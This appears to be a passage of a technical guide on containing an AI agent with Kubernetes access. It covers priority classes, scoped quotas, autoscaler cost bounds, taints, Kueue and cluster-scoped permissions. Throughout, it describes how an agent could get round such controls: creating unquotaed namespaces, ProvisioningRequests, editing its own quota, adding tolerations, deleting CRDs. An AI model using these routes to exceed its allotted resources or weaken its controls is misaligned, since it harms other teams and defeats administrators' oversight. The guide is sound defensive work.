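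The kubelet ignores disruption budgets when it evicts pods, and in an emergency it may give them no grace period. `preemptionPolicy: Never` has no effect on these evictions either, so an agent's non-preempting pod can still cause them by using too much memory. The quota's `limits.memory` entry and the LimitRange's maximum both cap that memory use.

### Restricting the agent to one class

A quota with the `PriorityClass` scope applies only to pods of certain classes. The following one makes the API server refuse every pod in `agent-dev` that doesn't use `agent-low`:

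```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: only-agent-low
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  hard:
    pods: "0"
  scopeSelector:
    matchExpressions:
    - scopeName: PriorityClass
      operator: NotIn
      values: ["agent-low"]
```

`NotIn` also matches pods that don't name a class, which would otherwise run at the cluster's default priority. The administrator should add `agent-low` to the agent's existing Deployments before creating this quota, or the quota will reject replacements for their pods.

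The opposite approach, a cap of zero with `operator: In` and a list of forbidden classes, is weaker. The scope matches classes by name, so it misses a class added later, even one with a value of a billion. *Priority in ResourceQuota* (Zhang and Choudhary, 2017), the design document for the scope, explains that Kubernetes accepts quotas for classes that don't exist. A misspelled name in the list therefore has no visible effect. With `NotIn`, a misspelled name blocks all of the agent's pods, so somebody will notice the error quickly.

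The cap can be above zero. In an example in the Kubernetes documentation, one namespace has a separate quota for each of three priority classes, with 5 cores for `low` and 10 for `medium`. An administrator could likewise let the agent run one small pod at normal priority for urgent repairs. Quotas scoped to priority classes can cap pods, CPU, memory and local disk space, but not GPUs or volume claims.

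A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can check the number itself, because the Priority plugin has already written it into the pod by the time the policy runs. This rule for new pods in `agent-dev` also covers the long grace period described earlier:

```
object.spec.priority < 0 &&
object.spec.preemptionPolicy == "Never" &&
object.spec.terminationGracePeriodSeconds <= 30
```

This control still works if somebody deletes `agent-low` and recreates it with a higher value, whereas the quota would allow the new value. Both controls are less effective if the agent can edit them, or if it can create PriorityClasses and pods elsewhere in the cluster.

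### Requiring a quota for a class in every namespace

A quota in `agent-dev` does nothing in other namespaces. If the agent also has rights in a namespace called `staging`, it can use `high-priority` there. The API server's `limitedResources` setting, mentioned earlier for storage classes, reverses the default, so that nobody can use a listed class unless the namespace has a quota for it:

```yaml
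limitedResources:
- resource: pods
  matchScopes:
  - scopeName: PriorityClass
    operator: In
    values: ["high-priority"]
- resource: pods
  matchContains: ["requests.example.com/gpu"]
```

This list belongs in the ResourceQuota plugin's part of an `AdmissionConfiguration` file, as the Kubernetes documentation shows. The administrator passes the file's path to the API server with `--admission-control-config-file`. The first entry restricts the class. To allow it in a namespace called `shop`, the administrator creates a quota there whose `PriorityClass` scope selects `high-priority`, with a cap such as `pods: "10"`. A quota without that scope doesn't allow the class, according to Zhang and Choudhary, so the main quota on `agent-dev` doesn't make it available to the agent.

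The second entry does the same for a named resource. A pod that requests `example.com/gpu` needs a quota for that resource in its namespace. Pods in a new namespace without any quota therefore can't request GPUs under this name, whereas by default they could request any number.

The two system classes belong on the list too, but only after the administrator has created matching quotas in `kube-system`, the namespace for the cluster's own components, and in any other namespace that uses these classes. Without those quotas, the API server would refuse to create replacements for pods such as the cluster's DNS servers. Existing pods would keep running, so the mistake might go unnoticed until a node failed.

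Changing `operator: In` to `operator: Exists` makes the setting cover every class, including future ones. Pods that name no class still pass the quota check unless the cluster has a global default class. In that case, the Priority plugin gives them the default class before the check, so every namespace needs a quota for that class.

Administrators who run their own API server can always use this setting. Customers of a managed service should first check the documentation to see whether their provider exposes this flag or an equivalent.

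Where the setting isn't available, a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can enforce most of the same restrictions. The rule `object.spec.priority <= 0`, bound to all namespaces except `kube-system` and those that need high priorities, rejects pods whose class has a priority above zero, whatever the class is called. The policy can't count the pods that use a class, so the exempt namespaces still need scoped quotas. If the cluster has a global default priority above zero, the rule needs that value instead of zero.

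### Blocking other teams' pods without evicting them

As described earlier, an anti-affinity rule that covers other namespaces can keep other teams' pods out of a whole zone. Suppose the agent wants its web pods in separate data center zones and copies this rule from an example:

```yaml
affinity:
  podAntiAffinity:
    requiredDuringSchedulingIgnoredDuringExecution:
    - topologyKey: topology.kubernetes.io/zone
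      namespaceSelector: {}
      labelSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: web}
```

The empty `namespaceSelector` selects all namespaces. If the production website also uses the label `app: web` and runs in two of three zones, the agent's pod goes to the third, and then no production web pod can start there. This may go unnoticed until one of the other zones fails and the website needs the third.

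A production pod can evict a low-priority agent pod only if it can then run on the same node. The scheduler doesn't evict a pod from one node to make another node usable. Suppose a production pod must run in a particular zone, but an anti-affinity rule prevents it from sharing that zone with the agent's pod. If the agent's node is otherwise full of important pods, the production pod stays pending even though the rest of the zone is empty.

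The zero quota with the `CrossNamespacePodAffinity` scope, mentioned earlier, closes this gap:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: no-cross-namespace-affinity
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  hard:
    pods: "0"
  scopeSelector:
    matchExpressions:
    - scopeName: CrossNamespacePodAffinity
      operator: Exists
```

The scope matches pods that set `namespaces` or `namespaceSelector`. If the agent removes the `namespaceSelector` line, the API server accepts the pod, and the rule then spreads only the agent's own pods across zones, as intended. The administrator can also list this scope under `limitedResources`, so that every namespace needs a quota before its pods can use these fields.

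### Priorities for pod groups

Some programs, such as large training jobs, are useful only if all their pods run at once. Kubernetes can represent these pods as a PodGroup, an object that lets the scheduler treat them as a unit. PodGroups reached beta in v1.37 but are off by default and are enabled with the `GenericWorkload` setting.

A PodGroup has its own `priorityClassName`, which the Priority plugin converts to a number, as it does for pods. That number determines the group's place in the queue and which pods the group may displace. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Group Disruption and Priority*, the scheduler won't place a group whose pods have a different priority from the group's own.

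A group's disruption mode also determines whether the scheduler can evict its pods one by one (`single`, the default) or must evict them all together (`all`). In v1.36, the scheduler could still evict one member of an `all` group to make room for an ordinary pod, leaving the rest running uselessly. In v1.37, it applies the mode in this case too, according to the Kubernetes project's account of the release.

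This wastes less capacity, but a wrongly prioritized pod can do more damage. If an eight-pod training job uses the mode `all`, a single higher-priority pod from an agent can now stop the whole job, even when it needs the space of only one of the eight pods.

The `PriorityClass` quota scope applies to pods, and the documentation doesn't extend it to PodGroup objects, so the agent could probably create a group with a forbidden class in `agent-dev`. That shouldn't help it, because the group's pods need the same priority value as the group to run, and the API server checks each pod against the quota. But the scheduler compares only priority values, so the pods could use a different class with the same value. A quota that forbids only listed class names wouldn't block that class, while the `NotIn` quota and the rule on `object.spec.priority` would.

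The quota entry `count/podgroups.scheduling.k8s.io: "0"` keeps the agent from creating PodGroups. If the agent runs Jobs, the administrator should test the entry first, because in v1.37 the Job controller can create a PodGroup for each Job, and the quota would block those too.

For pod groups, `preemptionPolicy` depends on another setting, `PodGroupPreemptionPolicy`. When that setting is on, a group takes the policy from its priority class, and all its pods must have the same policy. A group in `agent-low` then can't evict anything, however many pods it has.

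### Evictions caused by resizes

Kubernetes v1.37 has an alpha feature, off by default, that evicts lower-priority pods to make room for a resize. Its design proposal, *KEP-5836*, keeps most of the preemption rules that apply to new pods. `preemptionPolicy: Never` still applies, evicted pods get their grace period, and Kubernetes respects disruption budgets only where possible.

When a pod grows, the scheduler looks for victims only on that pod's node and makes room only for the increase, which is 1.5 cores for a pod that grows from 0.5 to 2. If a victim belongs to a group with the mode `all`, the scheduler also removes the group's other members, even those on other nodes.

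Quotas already cover these resizes. Under *KEP-1287*, Kubernetes' proposal for resizing running pods, the quota counts the largest of three amounts: the amount requested for the pod, the amount the node has allocated to it, and the amount in effect. An increase still waiting for room therefore counts against the quota unless the node has rejected it as impossible. A reduction frees quota only after the node has applied it.

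A quota scoped to a priority class needs to cap CPU and memory as well as the number of pods. Suppose the quota caps only the number of `high-priority` pods the agent can run, at two. The agent can start both at 0.25 cores, when there is spare capacity, and later grow each to the LimitRange's maximum of 2 cores, evicting neighboring pods to make room. The quota allows this because the number of pods stays at two. Adding `requests.cpu: "1"` to the scoped quota makes the API server refuse the increase before the scheduler looks for pods to evict.

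The administrator can also turn off these evictions for a single node by adding an entry to the `spec.podPreemptionPolicy.disableResizePreemption` list in the Node object. This is meant for nodes that can grow, where adding capacity is better than evicting a pod. The setting doesn't affect new pods, which can still displace others on that node.

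## Node pools: why the same quota can cost very different amounts

A ResourceQuota ignores which machine a pod runs on. According to the Kubernetes documentation, it "creates no restrictions around nodes". One core counts the same against the `agent-dev` quota whether it is on a small general-purpose machine or on one with eight GPUs or several terabytes of memory. The cloud provider bills for whole machines, so pods that request 2 cores in total can cost 20 cents or several hundred dollars an hour, depending on where they run.

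Most clusters group their machines into node pools, where every machine has the same type and labels. The examples below use two pools with made-up prices. `general` has machines with 4 cores and 16 GiB of memory at $0.20 an hour each. `highmem` has very large machines at $30 an hour each and can grow to ten machines.

### How a pod ends up in an expensive pool

The author of a manifest can steer a pod toward a pool with these fields:

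| Field | Effect |
|---|---|
| `nodeSelector` | The pod runs only on nodes with the given labels |
| Required node affinity | The same, with operators such as `In` and `NotIn` |
| Preferred node affinity | The scheduler favors matching nodes but accepts others |
| `tolerations` | The pod may run on nodes with a matching taint |

A taint is a mark on a node that keeps pods away unless they have a toleration for it. A toleration allows a pod to run on the node, but the scheduler can still place it elsewhere, so a pod that has to run on a tainted node usually needs a node selector too.

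An agent can choose an expensive pool while trying to fix a real problem. Suppose a program keeps exceeding its memory limit, and the agent notices nodes with the label `example.com/pool: highmem`. It might add that label to the `nodeSelector` to give the program more memory, but the container keeps its old limit and crashes on the new machine too.

If no existing machine can take the pod, an autoscaler buys one. The Kubernetes project sponsors two, Cluster Autoscaler and Karpenter. According to Kubernetes' *Node Autoscaling*, both go by the pods' requests and placement rules, and neither directly considers how busy the pods are. Kubernetes' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how Cluster Autoscaler proceeds:

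1. The scheduler finds no node for a pod and marks it as unschedulable.
2. Cluster Autoscaler checks for such pods every 10 seconds by default.
3. For each pool, it simulates an empty new machine and tests whether the pod would fit. If the pod has a `nodeSelector` or a required node affinity, only pools with matching labels qualify.
4. If several pools qualify, a setting called the expander determines which one grows.
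5. It orders the machine from the cloud provider. If the machine hasn't joined the cluster after 15 minutes, it may try another pool.

The default expander picks a pool at random. If neither pool has a taint, the autoscaler can therefore buy a $30 machine for a pod that doesn't name any pool. The `priority` expander lets the administrator rank the pools instead. On GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service, the autoscaler tries to expand the cheapest suitable pool, according to Google Cloud's *About GKE cluster autoscaling*. Neither method helps if the pod's selector rules out every pool but the expensive one.

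Karpenter doesn't need pools of identical machines. The administrator writes a NodePool object that lists permitted properties, and Karpenter picks a machine type that satisfies both the NodePool and the pod. Karpenter's *NodePools* explains that if the NodePool doesn't restrict a property, Karpenter may choose any value the cloud provider offers. If machine type is unrestricted, an agent could name a GPU machine type in its pod's `nodeSelector` and get that machine. The zero caps on GPUs don't prevent this, because the pod doesn't request a GPU.

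### What 20 small pods can cost

Small pods normally share a machine, but a manifest can require a separate machine for each one. Suppose the agent wants a cache to survive the loss of any machine and creates a Deployment with 20 replicas and this pod template:

```yaml
metadata:
  labels: {app: cache}
spec:
  nodeSelector:
    example.com/pool: highmem
  affinity:
    podAntiAffinity:
      requiredDuringSchedulingIgnoredDuringExecution:
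      - topologyKey: kubernetes.io/hostname
        labelSelector:
          matchLabels: {app: cache}
  containers:
  - name: cache
    image: registry.example.com/cache:2.1
    resources:
      requests: {cpu: 100m, memory: 512Mi}
      limits: {cpu: 200m, memory: 1Gi}
```

The anti-affinity rule prevents any two `cache` pods from sharing a node. It covers only the agent's namespace, so the quota against cross-namespace rules allows it. The pods also satisfy the LimitRange, and together they request only 2 cores and 10 GiB. In this example, they run at the default priority of zero and the `highmem` pool is empty.

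Each pending pod needs at most one new machine, and the autoscaler doesn't grow a pool past its maximum. This gives an upper bound:

```
machines added <= min(pod quota, pool maximum)
cost per hour  <= min(pod quota, pool maximum) * price per machine
```

With a quota of 20 pods and a pool maximum of 10 machines, the autoscaler adds ten machines, which together cost $300 an hour. Ten pods run and the other ten stay pending. If the agent creates the pods at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, the company pays for 64 hours, or $19,200.

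The quota shows 2 of 8 cores and 20 of 20 pods in use in every row of this table:

| Where the 20 pods run | New machines | Per hour | Over 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| On existing machines with room | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Together on one `general` machine | 1 | $0.20 | $12.80 |
| Together on one `highmem` machine | 1 | $30 | $1,920 |
| One per `highmem` machine, pool maximum 10 | 10 | $300 | $19,200 |
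| One per `highmem` machine, pool maximum 20 or more | 20 | $600 | $38,400 |

The bound on cost doesn't depend on the CPU quota, so lowering `requests.cpu` from 8 cores to 2 would leave it unchanged, while lowering `pods` from 20 to 5 would halve it to $150 an hour.

If the pods could run on several pools, in the worst case they fill the most expensive one first. With a third pool at $12 an hour, the ten pods that don't fit into `highmem` could add another $120 an hour.

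The autoscaler won't correct the waste over the weekend. It normally removes a machine whose pods request less than half of its CPU and memory, if those pods can move elsewhere. The `cache` pods can't, because every other machine in the pool already has one. According to the Kubernetes FAQ, pods placed one per node this way always block the removal of their nodes. A single pod can also keep its machine running if its manifest has the annotation `cluster-autoscaler.kubernetes.io/safe-to-evict: "false"`, which an agent might add to keep a long task from being interrupted.

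A preferred anti-affinity rule would avoid most of this cost. The scheduler spreads the pods over existing machines and puts several on one machine if it has to, so the rule alone never leaves a pod pending. An administrator can use a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy to refuse required anti-affinity rules in the agent's namespace, but must also consider other ways to claim a whole machine, such as reserving one of its network ports.

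### A quota caps use at one time, not total spending

Ten `highmem` machines cost $300 in the first hour and $216,000 over 30 days, but the recorded quota usage stays the same throughout. Kubernetes has no quota entry for core-hours or dollars.

The administrator therefore needs the cloud provider's spending alert and somebody who can act on it at the weekend. A scheduled task under a different account can also set the `pods` quota to zero on Friday evening and then scale the agent's Deployments to zero.

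### Cases that exceed the bound

The bound holds only if machines disappear at the same time as their pods. By default, Cluster Autoscaler removes a machine only after it has been unneeded for 10 minutes. If the agent deletes its `cache` pods and redeploys them in another pool, the company briefly pays for both sets of machines. Each purchase also suspends removals across the cluster for 10 minutes by default, so an agent that triggers a purchase every few minutes can keep idle machines running.

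A GKE node pool for a multi-machine slice of TPUs, Google's AI chips, grows from zero machines to its full size in one step. In Google Cloud's example, the pool always has either 0 or 64 machines. The quota of 20 pods doesn't limit how many machines such a pool adds, so the agent's quota needs a zero entry for TPUs as well as for GPUs.

A more serious exception is the ProvisioningRequest, an object used to request capacity from Cluster Autoscaler for a group of pods, given a pod template and a count. With one of its classes, the autoscaler adds machines for all the pods before any of them exist. A ResourceQuota on pods and cores counts only pods that exist, so it doesn't limit this request. An agent could request machines for 500 pods in a namespace that allows 20, subject only to the autoscaler's own limits.

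Open-source Cluster Autoscaler ignores ProvisioningRequest objects unless the administrator sets `--enable-provisioning-requests=true`, but current GKE versions support them. If the agent doesn't need them, its Role should not include them, and the quota can block them with `count/provisioningrequests.autoscaling.x-k8s.io: "0"`. The Role should also leave out CapacityBuffers, newer objects that keep spare machines ready for pods of a given size.

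### The priority below which pods buy no machines

The `agent-low` class from the previous section already prevents the weekend bill on clusters that use Cluster Autoscaler. The autoscaler treats pods below a priority cutoff, −10 by default, as expendable. These pods neither cause it to add machines nor stop it from removing them. Google Cloud gives the same value for GKE.

| Pod's priority | Can cause a purchase | Can keep a machine from removal |
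|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual default) | Yes | Yes |
| −10 | Yes | Yes |
| −11 | No | No |
| −1,000 (`agent-low`) | No | No |

With `agent-low`, the 20 `cache` pods would wait for room on machines the company already pays for. If the `highmem` pool had no machines, none of them would start.

The cutoff works only if the agent can't pick another class, which the `NotIn` quota on `agent-dev` ensures. The administrator can change the cutoff with the flag `--expendable-pods-priority-cutoff`, though the Kubernetes project advises against it. Versions of Cluster Autoscaler before 1.12 had a cutoff of 0, so older guides may give that number.

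This is the simplest of the remedies, since it needs no new objects. It suits test runs and other work that can wait, but not an agent that has to add replicas to a production service during a traffic peak, when the cluster is probably full. It may not work with Karpenter, whose NodePool settings include no such cutoff. On a Karpenter cluster, the administrator should assume that a pod in `agent-low` can still trigger the purchase of a node.

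### Maximum sizes for pools

Every pool that an autoscaler manages should have a maximum. In Cluster Autoscaler, the argument `--nodes=0:10:highmem` lets the pool `highmem` have between 0 and 10 machines. Other flags cap the whole cluster, but their defaults are too high to limit anybody's bill:

| Flag | What it caps | Default maximum |
|---|---|---|
| `--max-nodes-total` | Machines in all pools | None |
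| `--cores-total` | Cores in the cluster | 320,000 |
| `--memory-total` | Gigabytes of memory in the cluster | 6,400,000 |

A pool that the administrator forgets to list may have a very high maximum. Crusoe, a cloud provider, warns in *CMK Cluster Autoscaler Best practices and Known Limitations* that its autoscaler lets a pool missing from the `--nodes` arguments have between 1 and 254 machines. To keep a pool at a fixed size, the administrator has to list it with equal minimum and maximum values.

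On GKE, `--max-nodes` sets the maximum number of nodes per zone, so `--max-nodes=10` allows 30 machines if `highmem` covers three zones. The quota of 20 pods is then the tighter limit, and the agent's cache could cost $600 an hour, twice what the administrator expected. `--total-max-nodes` caps the total number of nodes across all zones.

Lowering a node pool's maximum size doesn't immediately remove machines. If `highmem` has ten machines and the administrator lowers the maximum to three, the GKE autoscaler stops adding machines but removes existing ones only if they are underused and it can move their pods elsewhere. To stop the spending, the administrator has to delete the agent's pods or resize the pool by hand.

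A maximum on a shared pool also makes teams compete for its machines. If the agent's pods occupy all ten `highmem` machines, there may be no room for another team's pod, and the autoscaler can't add an eleventh machine. Kubernetes (2019) recommended combining a maximum cluster size with pod priorities to control the bill while still making room for important services.

A separate pool for the agent avoids the competition. Suppose the pool `agent` has the same $0.20 machines as `general` and a maximum of three. Three machines have 12 cores, which is enough for the quota of 8 cores and the system programs that run on every node. The pool then costs at most $0.60 an hour, or $38.40 over the weekend and $432 over 30 days. But it limits the agent's costs only if the agent can't use the other pools.

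### Limits in Karpenter

A Karpenter NodePool has no limit unless the administrator sets one. Without it, only the cloud provider's account quotas stop the pool from growing. The `limits` field can cap CPU, memory, GPUs and the number of machines:

```yaml
apiVersion: karpenter.sh/v1
kind: NodePool
metadata:
  name: agent
spec:
  template:
    spec:
      requirements:
      - key: karpenter.k8s.aws/instance-category
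        operator: In
        values: ["m"]
      - key: karpenter.k8s.aws/instance-cpu
        operator: In
        values: ["4"]
  limits:
    cpu: "12"
    nodes: 3
```

This leaves out the rest of the machine template. The `requirements` matter as much as the limits. A limit of 12 cores costs little on general-purpose machines and much more on machines with GPUs, and without requirements an agent can use its selector to choose either. Karpenter's *Scheduling* notes that a pod whose constraints fall outside the NodePool's won't deploy, so an agent that asks this pool for a 64-core machine won't get one.

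Karpenter adds machines in parallel and its record of current usage lags behind, so it can exceed a limit when many pods arrive at once. Twenty new pods that each need a machine can cause this, so the administrator should set the limit somewhat below the largest acceptable number.

Limits also apply to each NodePool separately. A cluster with five NodePools limited to 100 cores each can grow to 500 cores, and any new NodePool adds its own allowance to that total. The agent must therefore not have permission to edit NodePools.

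### CapacityQuota: a cap on machines across pools

The Kubernetes autoscaler project considered using ResourceQuotas to limit machines, but its design proposal, *Granular Resource Limits in Node Autoscalers*, gives two reasons why they don't work. An autoscaler doesn't always pack pods onto machines in the best way, so with a quota of 64 CPUs it may still buy more than 64. A ResourceQuota also belongs to one namespace, while machines belong to the whole cluster.

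The proposal instead introduces the CapacityQuota, a cluster-scoped object that selects machines by label and caps their total CPU, memory, GPUs or number. This one allows at most three `highmem` machines:

```yaml
apiVersion: autoscaling.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: CapacityQuota
metadata:
  name: few-highmem-machines
spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      example.com/pool: highmem
  limits:
    resources:
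      nodes: 3
```

Without a selector, the cap covers every machine in the cluster, including those in pools the autoscaler creates itself. The administrator can't set a maximum for those pools in advance.

GKE supports CapacityQuota from version 1.36.2-gke.2064000. Google Cloud's *Configure granular resource limits* includes a test that shows how a machine's cores differ from the cores a pod requests. A CapacityQuota allows 8 CPUs, and a Deployment asks for 16 pods of half a core each, also 8 in total. Some of the pods stay pending because every machine reserves part of its CPU for system components. An event on each pending pod names the CapacityQuota that blocked the new machine, so an agent that reads these events can tell a spending limit from a fault.

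A CapacityQuota limits only the autoscaler, so a person can still add machines by hand. The autoscaler may slightly exceed the limit in rare cases, and it doesn't remove existing machines that are over the limit. After creating a CapacityQuota, the administrator should check that its condition `cluster-autoscaler.kubernetes.io/valid` is `True`, because GKE doesn't enforce the quota until then.

Karpenter did not yet support CapacityQuota when Red Hat opened the ticket *Implement protected CapacityQuota with cluster-wide Node Limit for AutoNode*. Red Hat plans to adopt CapacityQuota once Karpenter has a first implementation, and to protect the object with a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy.

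### Taints, and who may tolerate them

The limits so far cap how many machines the autoscaler may buy for everybody. A taint on the `highmem` pool determines which pods may use it at all:

```yaml
taints:
- key: example.com/highmem
  value: "true"
  effect: NoSchedule
```

A pod without a matching toleration can't run on a tainted `highmem` node, and the autoscaler won't add one for it. This prevents pods from using the expensive nodes by accident, including when the random expander would have picked them, but an agent can still read "node had untolerated taint" in an event and add the toleration with a few lines in the manifest. A toleration with the operator `Exists` and no key matches every taint in the cluster.

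The taint therefore needs a rule about who may tolerate it. The following ValidatingAdmissionPolicy expression, for pods in `agent-dev`, allows only the taint of the agent's own pool and two that Kubernetes handles itself:

```
!has(object.spec.tolerations) ||
object.spec.tolerations.all(t, has(t.key) && t.key in [
  "example.com/agent",
  "node.kubernetes.io/not-ready",
  "node.kubernetes.io/unreachable"])
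```

The last two keys are needed because a default admission plugin adds tolerations for them to almost every pod. Without these keys, the policy would reject all of the agent's pods. The policy has to cover updates as well as new pods, since Kubernetes lets users add tolerations to existing pods.

The PodTolerationRestriction plugin does something similar through annotations on the namespace. It adds the namespace's default tolerations to each pod, then checks the pod's tolerations against a permitted list. The Kubernetes v1.36 documentation still lists the plugin as alpha and off by default, as it has been since v1.7. Customers of a managed service often can't turn it on.

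Another optional plugin, ExtendedResourceToleration, suits GPU pools. The administrator taints the GPU machines with the name of the GPU resource, and the plugin adds the matching toleration to pods that request a GPU. Users who need a GPU then don't have to write the toleration themselves, so the administrator can add a rule that rejects it in any pod that doesn't request one.

### Tying the namespace to one pool

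Taints protect only the pools that have one. If somebody adds an expensive pool next month and forgets the taint, the agent can use it. It is safer to require that the agent's pods run in the `agent` pool:

```
has(object.spec.nodeSelector) &&
"example.com/pool" in object.spec.nodeSelector &&
object.spec.nodeSelector["example.com/pool"] == "agent" &&
!has(object.spec.nodeName)
```

The policy doesn't need to check node affinity, because a pod must satisfy both its `nodeSelector` and its required affinity. Affinity rules can narrow the choice of nodes within the `agent` pool but can't place the pod outside it. A rule that only forbids the value `highmem` would have to check both fields, as well as every other label on the expensive machines.

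The last line stops the agent from assigning a pod directly to a node, which would bypass the scheduler and its check of `NoSchedule` taints. This policy should apply only when a pod is created, because the scheduler fills in `nodeName` later.

A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can refuse a pod but can't add the missing selector, so the agent has to include it in every manifest. The PodNodeSelector plugin adds it automatically. With that plugin and PodTolerationRestriction turned on, the namespace could look like this:

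```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: agent-dev
  annotations:
    scheduler.alpha.kubernetes.io/node-selector: example.com/pool=agent
    scheduler.alpha.kubernetes.io/defaultTolerations: >-
      [{"key": "example.com/agent", "operator": "Exists", "effect": "NoSchedule"}]
```

If the agent's manifest selects `highmem`, the two selectors conflict and the API server rejects the pod. If it specifies a machine type that the `agent` pool doesn't have, the selectors don't conflict, but no node satisfies both, so the pod stays pending. PodNodeSelector has been an alpha feature since v1.5 and is also off by default. An agent that can edit its own Namespace object could change the annotation, but the admission policy would still apply.

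The administrator should taint the `agent` pool too. Without a taint, other teams' pods can fill its three machines, and the agent's pods can't run anywhere else.

With the pool and the selector rule in place, the `cache` Deployment from the weekend example fails harmlessly. The API server refuses all 20 pods because their selector is `highmem`. If the agent changes the selector to `agent`, three pods run on three cheap machines and the other 17 wait.

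### Kueue: a quota for each type of machine

A strict rule of this kind is inconvenient if the agent sometimes has a good reason to use an expensive machine. Kueue, a job queueing system from the Kubernetes project, allows a separate quota for each type. The administrator describes each type of machine in an object called a ResourceFlavor, which lists the machines' labels. A ClusterQueue then sets a quota for each flavor, and a LocalQueue connects a namespace to it. For the agent, the quotas could be:

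| Flavor | CPU | Memory | Pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| `general` | 8 cores | 32 GiB | 20 |
| `highmem` | 2 cores | 64 GiB | 2 |

When the agent submits a job, Kueue keeps it suspended until a flavor has enough quota left. It then adds that flavor's node labels to the job's pods, so they run on the type of machine whose quota they used. A ResourceQuota would reject pods that exceed the quota instead of making the job wait.

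The limit of two pods keeps the cost at $60 an hour. The CPU quota alone would not limit the bill, because Kueue adds up requests, as a ResourceQuota does. Twenty pods requesting 0.1 cores each would fit into 2 cores of `highmem` and could still need 20 machines.

By default, Kueue manages only jobs labeled with a queue name. If an agent leaves out the label, Kueue doesn't hold back the job's pods. The administrator can have Kueue manage unlabeled jobs too, or reject them with an admission policy. The ResourceQuota should stay in place for pods that don't belong to a job.

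Kueue can also create ProvisioningRequests automatically, according to Google Cloud. The agent then doesn't need permission to create them, and the autoscaler adds machines for a job only after Kueue has checked the quota.

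## Cluster-wide objects, new namespaces and permission to change the quota

The controls on `agent-dev`, from the CPU cap to the node selector rule, apply only in that namespace. If the agent can create a pod in another namespace, the pod counts only toward that namespace's quota, if it has one. The `agent-dev` quota also doesn't count cluster-scoped objects or anything a controller creates in other namespaces at the agent's request. The quota is itself an object in the cluster, so an agent with permission to change it can raise the limits.

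### Namespaces without a quota

A new namespace has no ResourceQuota. An agent that can create a namespace and deploy to it could start 500 pods there while the `agent-dev` quota still shows 20 of 20 pods in use.

Even if an agent can create a namespace, a Role in `agent-dev` gives it no rights there. The agent also needs a ClusterRoleBinding, which applies to all namespaces, including future ones. Such a binding is risky even if the agent can't create namespaces, because many clusters already have namespaces without a quota, often including `default`. The command `kubectl get resourcequota -A` lists every quota in the cluster, and any namespace missing from the list has none.

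If the agent does need to create namespaces, RBAC can't restrict which ones. Philogene (2026), in *The Kubernetes MCP Server Setup I'd Trust to Let Agents Provision Namespaces*, points out that an identity that may create namespaces may create any namespace. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy that matches the agent's account can at least require a prefix:

```
object.metadata.name.startsWith("agent-dev-")
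```

Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 6, 2026* (2026) reports that developers are adding conditional authorization to the API server, which would let a permission depend on the content of the request.

### Giving every new namespace a quota

Philogene recommends creating a quota automatically with each namespace. Kyverno, a policy engine that runs in the cluster, can do this with a "generate" rule. Philogene's example gives every new namespace a quota of 4 cores, 8 GiB of memory and 20 pods.

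Kyverno creates the quota in a separate step after the API server has stored the namespace, so Philogene's statement that the quota exists the moment the namespace does is slightly too strong. This step adds to the usual delay before a new quota takes effect. Administrators who control the API server can use its `limitedResources` setting to refuse pods with a CPU request until a CPU quota is in force.

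The example leaves out two Kyverno settings worth adding. `synchronize: true` makes Kyverno restore the quota if somebody changes or deletes it, and `generateExisting: true` extends the rule to namespaces that already exist.

The larger problem is that the template limits the size of each namespace but not how many the agent can create. If the agent creates 25 namespaces, it gets 100 cores, 200 GiB and 500 pods. A ResourceQuota can't cap their number because namespaces are cluster-scoped, and a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can't count existing objects. Philogene suggests an expiry label and a cleanup program, which limit how long namespaces exist but not how many the agent creates in an hour.

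It is safer for the agent to propose the namespace in a pull request whose manifests include the quota. A person approves the manifests, and Argo CD or Flux applies them. Philogene recommends this for shared and production clusters and would let an agent create namespaces directly only in a sandbox. Philogene runs Qovery, which sells a platform for such requests, but the advice doesn't depend on that product.

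A policy engine also adds a risk, because it needs broad permissions to create objects in every namespace. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-122313* (2026) describes a critical Kyverno flaw that let users confined to a namespace gain privileges. The flaw affects versions from 1.17.0 onward and is fixed in 1.19.2. An administrator who relies on Kyverno to contain an agent has to patch Kyverno as carefully as Kubernetes.

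### Objects that belong to no namespace

The ResourceQuota plugin checks only requests for objects in a namespace. An entry such as `count/persistentvolumes` in the `agent-dev` quota therefore has no effect. These are the cluster-scoped objects that matter most for an agent:

| Object | What an agent could do with write access |
|---|---|
| PersistentVolume | Give its pods access to a node's file system or to an existing disk |
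| NodePool (Karpenter) | Add a pool with expensive machines and its own limits |
| PriorityClass | Create a class that outranks production pods |
| CustomResourceDefinition | Add object types that no quota entry covers, or delete a type in use |
| Webhook configuration | Read or change objects that other teams create |

Permission to create PersistentVolumes gives an agent more access than the volume claims it already uses. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, this permission covers `hostPath` volumes, which expose the node's own files. The Pod Security plugin doesn't prevent this, because it checks the pod, and the pod refers only to a claim. A claim can also be much smaller than its volume. If an administrator has registered a 1 TiB disk as a PersistentVolume, a 10 GiB claim can bind to it, and the quota counts only 10 GiB. The guide recommends that only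 trusted administrators and the storage controllers create PersistentVolumes, while everybody else uses claims.

The worst mistake with a CustomResourceDefinition is deleting it, because Kubernetes then also deletes every object of that type in all namespaces. An agent that deletes a `databases.example.com` definition because it looks unused could remove the objects behind every team's databases, and the responsible controller might then delete the databases themselves.

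A faulty webhook can stop work across the whole cluster. If the agent registers a webhook for all pods, sets its failure policy to `Fail` and then deletes the program behind it, the API server rejects every new pod.

For all five objects, the remedy is to give the agent no write permissions through a ClusterRoleBinding. Podala Narasimha's framework does this by giving agents only namespaced Roles. A RoleBinding can't grant access to any cluster-scoped object other than its own namespace, even if it refers to a ClusterRole that lists others. If the agent needs to see nodes or StorageClasses, a separate ClusterRole can grant it read-only access (`get`, `list` and `watch`).

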